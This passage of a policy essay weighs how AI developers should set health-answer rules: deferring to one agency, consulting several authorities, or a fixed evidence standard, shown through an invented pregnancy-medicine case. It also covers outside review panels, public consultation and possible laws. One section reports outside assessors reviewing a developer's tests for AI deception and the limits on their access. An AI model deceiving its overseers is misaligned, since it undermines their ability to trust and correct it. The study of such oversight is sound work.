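A simpler change would be to name several authorities for each subject, from different countries and professions, and have the assistant report their disagreements. The only medical evidence for this is that panels that mix professions are more cautious than those that don't. The developer would also need a rule for handling conflicts between authorities, which YouTube lacked when its two authorities disagreed during the pandemic.

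The benefit depends on how independently the authorities work. Suppose each of three authorities gives wrong advice on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong on 2.8% of questions (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If all three copy the same review, all three will be wrong on the same 10%, and the user will think that three experts have checked the answer.

Interested parties would try to influence which bodies are on the list. A drinks company would lobby to add an industry-funded foundation, and a ministry might object to a foreign regulator. This safeguard would cost the developer little, since most of the guidance is free to read, but users would get longer and less decisive answers. Some people who hear that authorities disagree about a vaccine will put off getting it.

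### When an agency changes its page overnight

Suppose a national health agency has long described an allergy tablet as acceptable in pregnancy. Overnight, the agency changes its page to "Do not take in pregnancy: risk of heart defects" without citing a new study. The CDC's page on vaccines and autism changed in roughly this way. In this invented case, existing studies cover 300,000 pregnancies and give a risk ratio for heart defects of 1.02, with a 95% interval of 0.95 to 1.09. About 8 in 1,000 babies have a heart defect anyway, so at the top of the interval the tablet would raise the figure to about 8.7. A woman who is ten weeks pregnant and has hay fever asks an AI assistant whether she can take the tablet.

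Under a single-authority rule, the assistant looks up the agency's page and repeats it. Today it tells her not to take the tablet because of the risk of heart defects, although yesterday it would have told her the tablet was acceptable. She does not learn that the advice is a day old or that the published studies found no clear increase in that risk.

Under a several-authorities rule, the assistant also checks two foreign regulators, the national society of obstetricians, and a specialist service on medicines in pregnancy. All four still accept the tablet. The assistant tells her that her national agency advised against it yesterday without citing a new study, and that the other four have not changed their advice. It also suggests that she ask a pharmacist or midwife.

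Under a fixed standard of evidence, the assistant describes the research before the agency's advice. It tells her that studies of about 300,000 pregnancies found no clear increase in heart defects, and that any increase is probably smaller than one extra case per 1,000 births. It adds that the agency now advises against the tablet but has not published its reasons, and that she could ask about alternatives until the reasons are published. Meanwhile, the developer's staff ask the agency for its evidence and begin a review.

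| Rule | If the agency is wrong | If the agency is right |
|---|---|---|
| Single authority | She gives up a useful medicine and worries about tablets she has already taken | She stops at once |
| Several authorities | She has to choose between experts, and the others may later copy the agency out of caution | Four out-of-date pages outweigh the correct one |
| Fixed standard | She gets an accurate account of the research | She may keep taking a harmful tablet until the evidence is public |

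The agency could be right without any new study. It may have reread the old ones and found that its earlier page was mistaken, as health authorities did when they accepted that COVID-19 was airborne. The developer's review should then find the same mistake, and the assistant's answer would change a week or so late. Or the agency may have decided to be more cautious about the same small uncertainty. The new advice is then consistent with the studies' findings, and the assistant can present it as a judgement about acceptable risk.

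The standard needs an exception for the dangerous case in which the agency has evidence that nobody else can see, such as confidential reports from doctors or an inspection that found contaminated tablets. The assistant would pass on an urgent safety warning immediately, putting it first in the answer and adding that the evidence was not yet public. If the agency published no evidence within 30 days, the assistant would go back to leading with the published research, while still mentioning the warning.

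A government could use the exception to push a false message by calling it urgent. The time limit would contain the damage but not prevent it. Even so, a fixed standard with this exception seems the best of the three rules, because the woman learns both what the studies found and what her government now advises. The developer can still use the other authorities as a prompt to check its own reading of the research.

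### A panel that can reopen a rule

The developer's staff might misread the research, so outsiders need a way to challenge them. A panel of nine could hear these challenges. A national academy of medicine, a federation of patient groups and an international network of guideline developers would each choose three members. Anyone could submit evidence that a rule was wrong. If five members agreed, the developer would have to reconsider the rule within 60 days and publish its reasons. The panel could not write the answer itself. The medical cases suggest that reviewers have most effect when an organisation has to respond to them, but those cases are few.

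OpenAI's Expert Council has no such power. The company says it remains responsible for its decisions, although it says members helped set priorities for parental controls and shape the tone of messages to parents. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that the council's eight members at the time unanimously warned against the erotic mode and that OpenAI kept developing it. In March 2026 the company postponed the launch indefinitely. According to The Decoder, it wanted to focus on other products and also cited internal concerns and technical challenges. Outsiders can't tell whether the council's warning contributed.

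Mathematicians have a more independent arrangement. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) describes a group of nine unpaid members, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, who plan to publish their recommendations and will advise any AI company that asks. OpenAI confirmed in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it is working with them. Publishing the recommendations makes it harder for companies to hide unwelcome advice. Unpaid work suits professors with secure salaries, but a health panel also needs nurses and patients, who would need a fee. Physicians who work without pay may also have drug companies as clients.

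Developers could weaken such a panel by limiting what it sees. In September 2026 Altman promised outside safety evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Two months later the company let in staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks spent on site reviewing the company's tests for behaviour such as deception.

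In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said this was far less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, said that only two of the four teams seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. These teams study safety, not health answers, but a health panel under the same limits would miss the most useful evidence, since a request to soften a rule is likely to be in an internal message.

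Paying nine members $1,500 a day for 40 days a year would cost $540,000, plus support staff. Delay is a bigger problem than the expense. The Lyme review took two years and the Oversight Board's advice on COVID-19 took nine months, and a health rule could be out of date by then. A company could also keep a rule it dislikes under permanent challenge by flooding the panel with petitions, so the panel would have to reject petitions that contain no new evidence.

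### Asking the public

Developers have also asked ordinary people what the rules should be. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, which shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own. A model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's version and did equally well in language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from the public constitution to Claude 3's.

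In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts. A model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and the participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. If OpenAI measured agreement by comparing answers two at a time, random rankings would have agreed half the time. Agreement was high on objectivity and expressing uncertainty, and disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

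Researchers and a reasoning model drafted the resulting proposals, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set others aside as impractical or contrary to the company's principles. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final wording with participants, and that a process with so many automated steps may lack legitimacy. The company also chose the prompts, which gives a developer an easy way to avoid an unwelcome result. Constantin reports that since the October 2026 revision, OpenAI has again asked the public where they disagree with the Spec. A trade association can flood an open invitation with responses more easily than it can flood a recruited sample.

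A thousand participants can help to decide how cautious an assistant should be when the evidence is weak, or whether it should give the official advice before the research, but they can't establish whether an allergy tablet causes heart defects. The disagreement over pseudoscience shows why developers need to treat these two kinds of question separately. If most participants preferred a gentler answer about homeopathy, the developer could change the tone without changing what the answer says about the trials.

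### Should a company overrule a government?

The main objection to a fixed standard of evidence is that an unelected company would overrule an elected government. A government agency answers to ministers and voters, but OpenAI, which says that more than one billion people use ChatGPT each week, answers mainly to its owners. Altman defended the erotic mode by writing that "we are not the elected moral police of the world", and by the same reasoning the company should not police a health agency.

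One reply is that an assistant's answer doesn't bind anyone. The agency can still approve or ban the tablet, and the assistant should always report the agency's decision and never advise people to break the law. Elections give a government the right to decide what insurers must cover, but they don't settle whether a tablet causes heart defects. Altman's remark was about what adults may choose to read, which is a question of values. Deferring to the agency is also a choice by the company, and it would let whoever controls the agency's website reach the company's users through the assistant.

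The reply only partly answers the objection. In a contagious epidemic, a government may need people to act together before the evidence is good, and an assistant that emphasises uncertainty to a billion people could weaken that effort. A developer can also be wrong, and the public cannot vote it out. The case for letting a company apply its own standard therefore depends partly on the public log and the outside panel, because without them people would have to take the company's judgment on trust.

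An outside panel can be captured too, as the history of American vaccine advice shows. An interested party would need the support of at least two of the three appointing bodies to control a majority of the proposed panel, and even then it could only make the developer reconsider a rule. Dividing the appointments protects less well against cultural capture, because the three bodies may well choose people who trained at the same hospitals and share the same outlook.

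Competition between AI developers helps, but it doesn't replace these safeguards. Other critics may argue that it does, since anyone who distrusts ChatGPT can ask Claude or Gemini. Competition stops one developer's mistake from reaching everybody, and it gives rivals a reason to expose one another's advertising. But patients can't easily tell which answer about a statin is more accurate, so they may choose the assistant that is friendlier or agrees with them. Competition also can't correct a bias that all the assistants share. Government pressure can affect all the large developers at once, because they all want the same contracts.

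### What could the law require?

A law could require these procedures without dictating any medical answer. It could make large developers publish their health rules in dated versions, log outside requests, keep old models available to auditors and protect employees who report undue influence. The US Congress could also extend Open Payments to make drug and device companies report what they pay AI developers and the people who write the developers' health rules.

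American courts might strike down part of such a law. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked sections of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation, because it found that they probably forced the companies to speak on controversial subjects. A duty to record who requested a change may have a better chance of surviving because it involves plainer facts.

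Legislators could avoid much of this problem by placing the duty on officials and requiring agencies to publish any request they make to an AI developer about what its assistant tells the public, with a short delay for genuine security matters. A published request would supply part of the link to particular officials that the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lacked. Officials could still hint at what they want in private, or ask a party colleague to make the request.

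*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a larger change, in which government would authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers that choose to join. Developers that met a body's standard would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly and have political weaknesses. He aims mainly at grave harms such as cyberattacks, fraud and physical injury, so the scheme would have to be extended to cover disputed health answers.

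Competition among certifiers would make it harder for one official to impose a view on every developer. It would also let developers shop for a lenient certifier, much as banks before the 2008 financial crisis could choose which agency rated their mortgage securities. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this. Government would still decide which certifiers to authorise, and a health secretary who disliked one certifier's standard on vaccines could press for its authorisation to be revoked.

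The greatest danger would be a law that defined medical truth or named the agency that decides it. In 2022 California made it unprofessional conduct for doctors to give patients false information about COVID-19 that contradicted "contemporary scientific consensus". A federal judge blocked the law in January 2023 because doctors couldn't tell what the phrase covered, and the legislature repealed it later that year. If a similar law had applied to AI assistants and made the CDC the judge of consensus, Kennedy's edit in November 2025 would have changed what they could legally say about autism.

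Even purely procedural laws can favour the companies they regulate, as Stigler's theory would predict. If the register, log and panel together cost $3 million a year, OpenAI could easily afford it, but a start-up with ten employees might close. Large developers would therefore have a reason to lobby for stricter paperwork requirements. Legislators could exempt assistants with few users, but a supplement company could then run a small health chatbot outside the rules.
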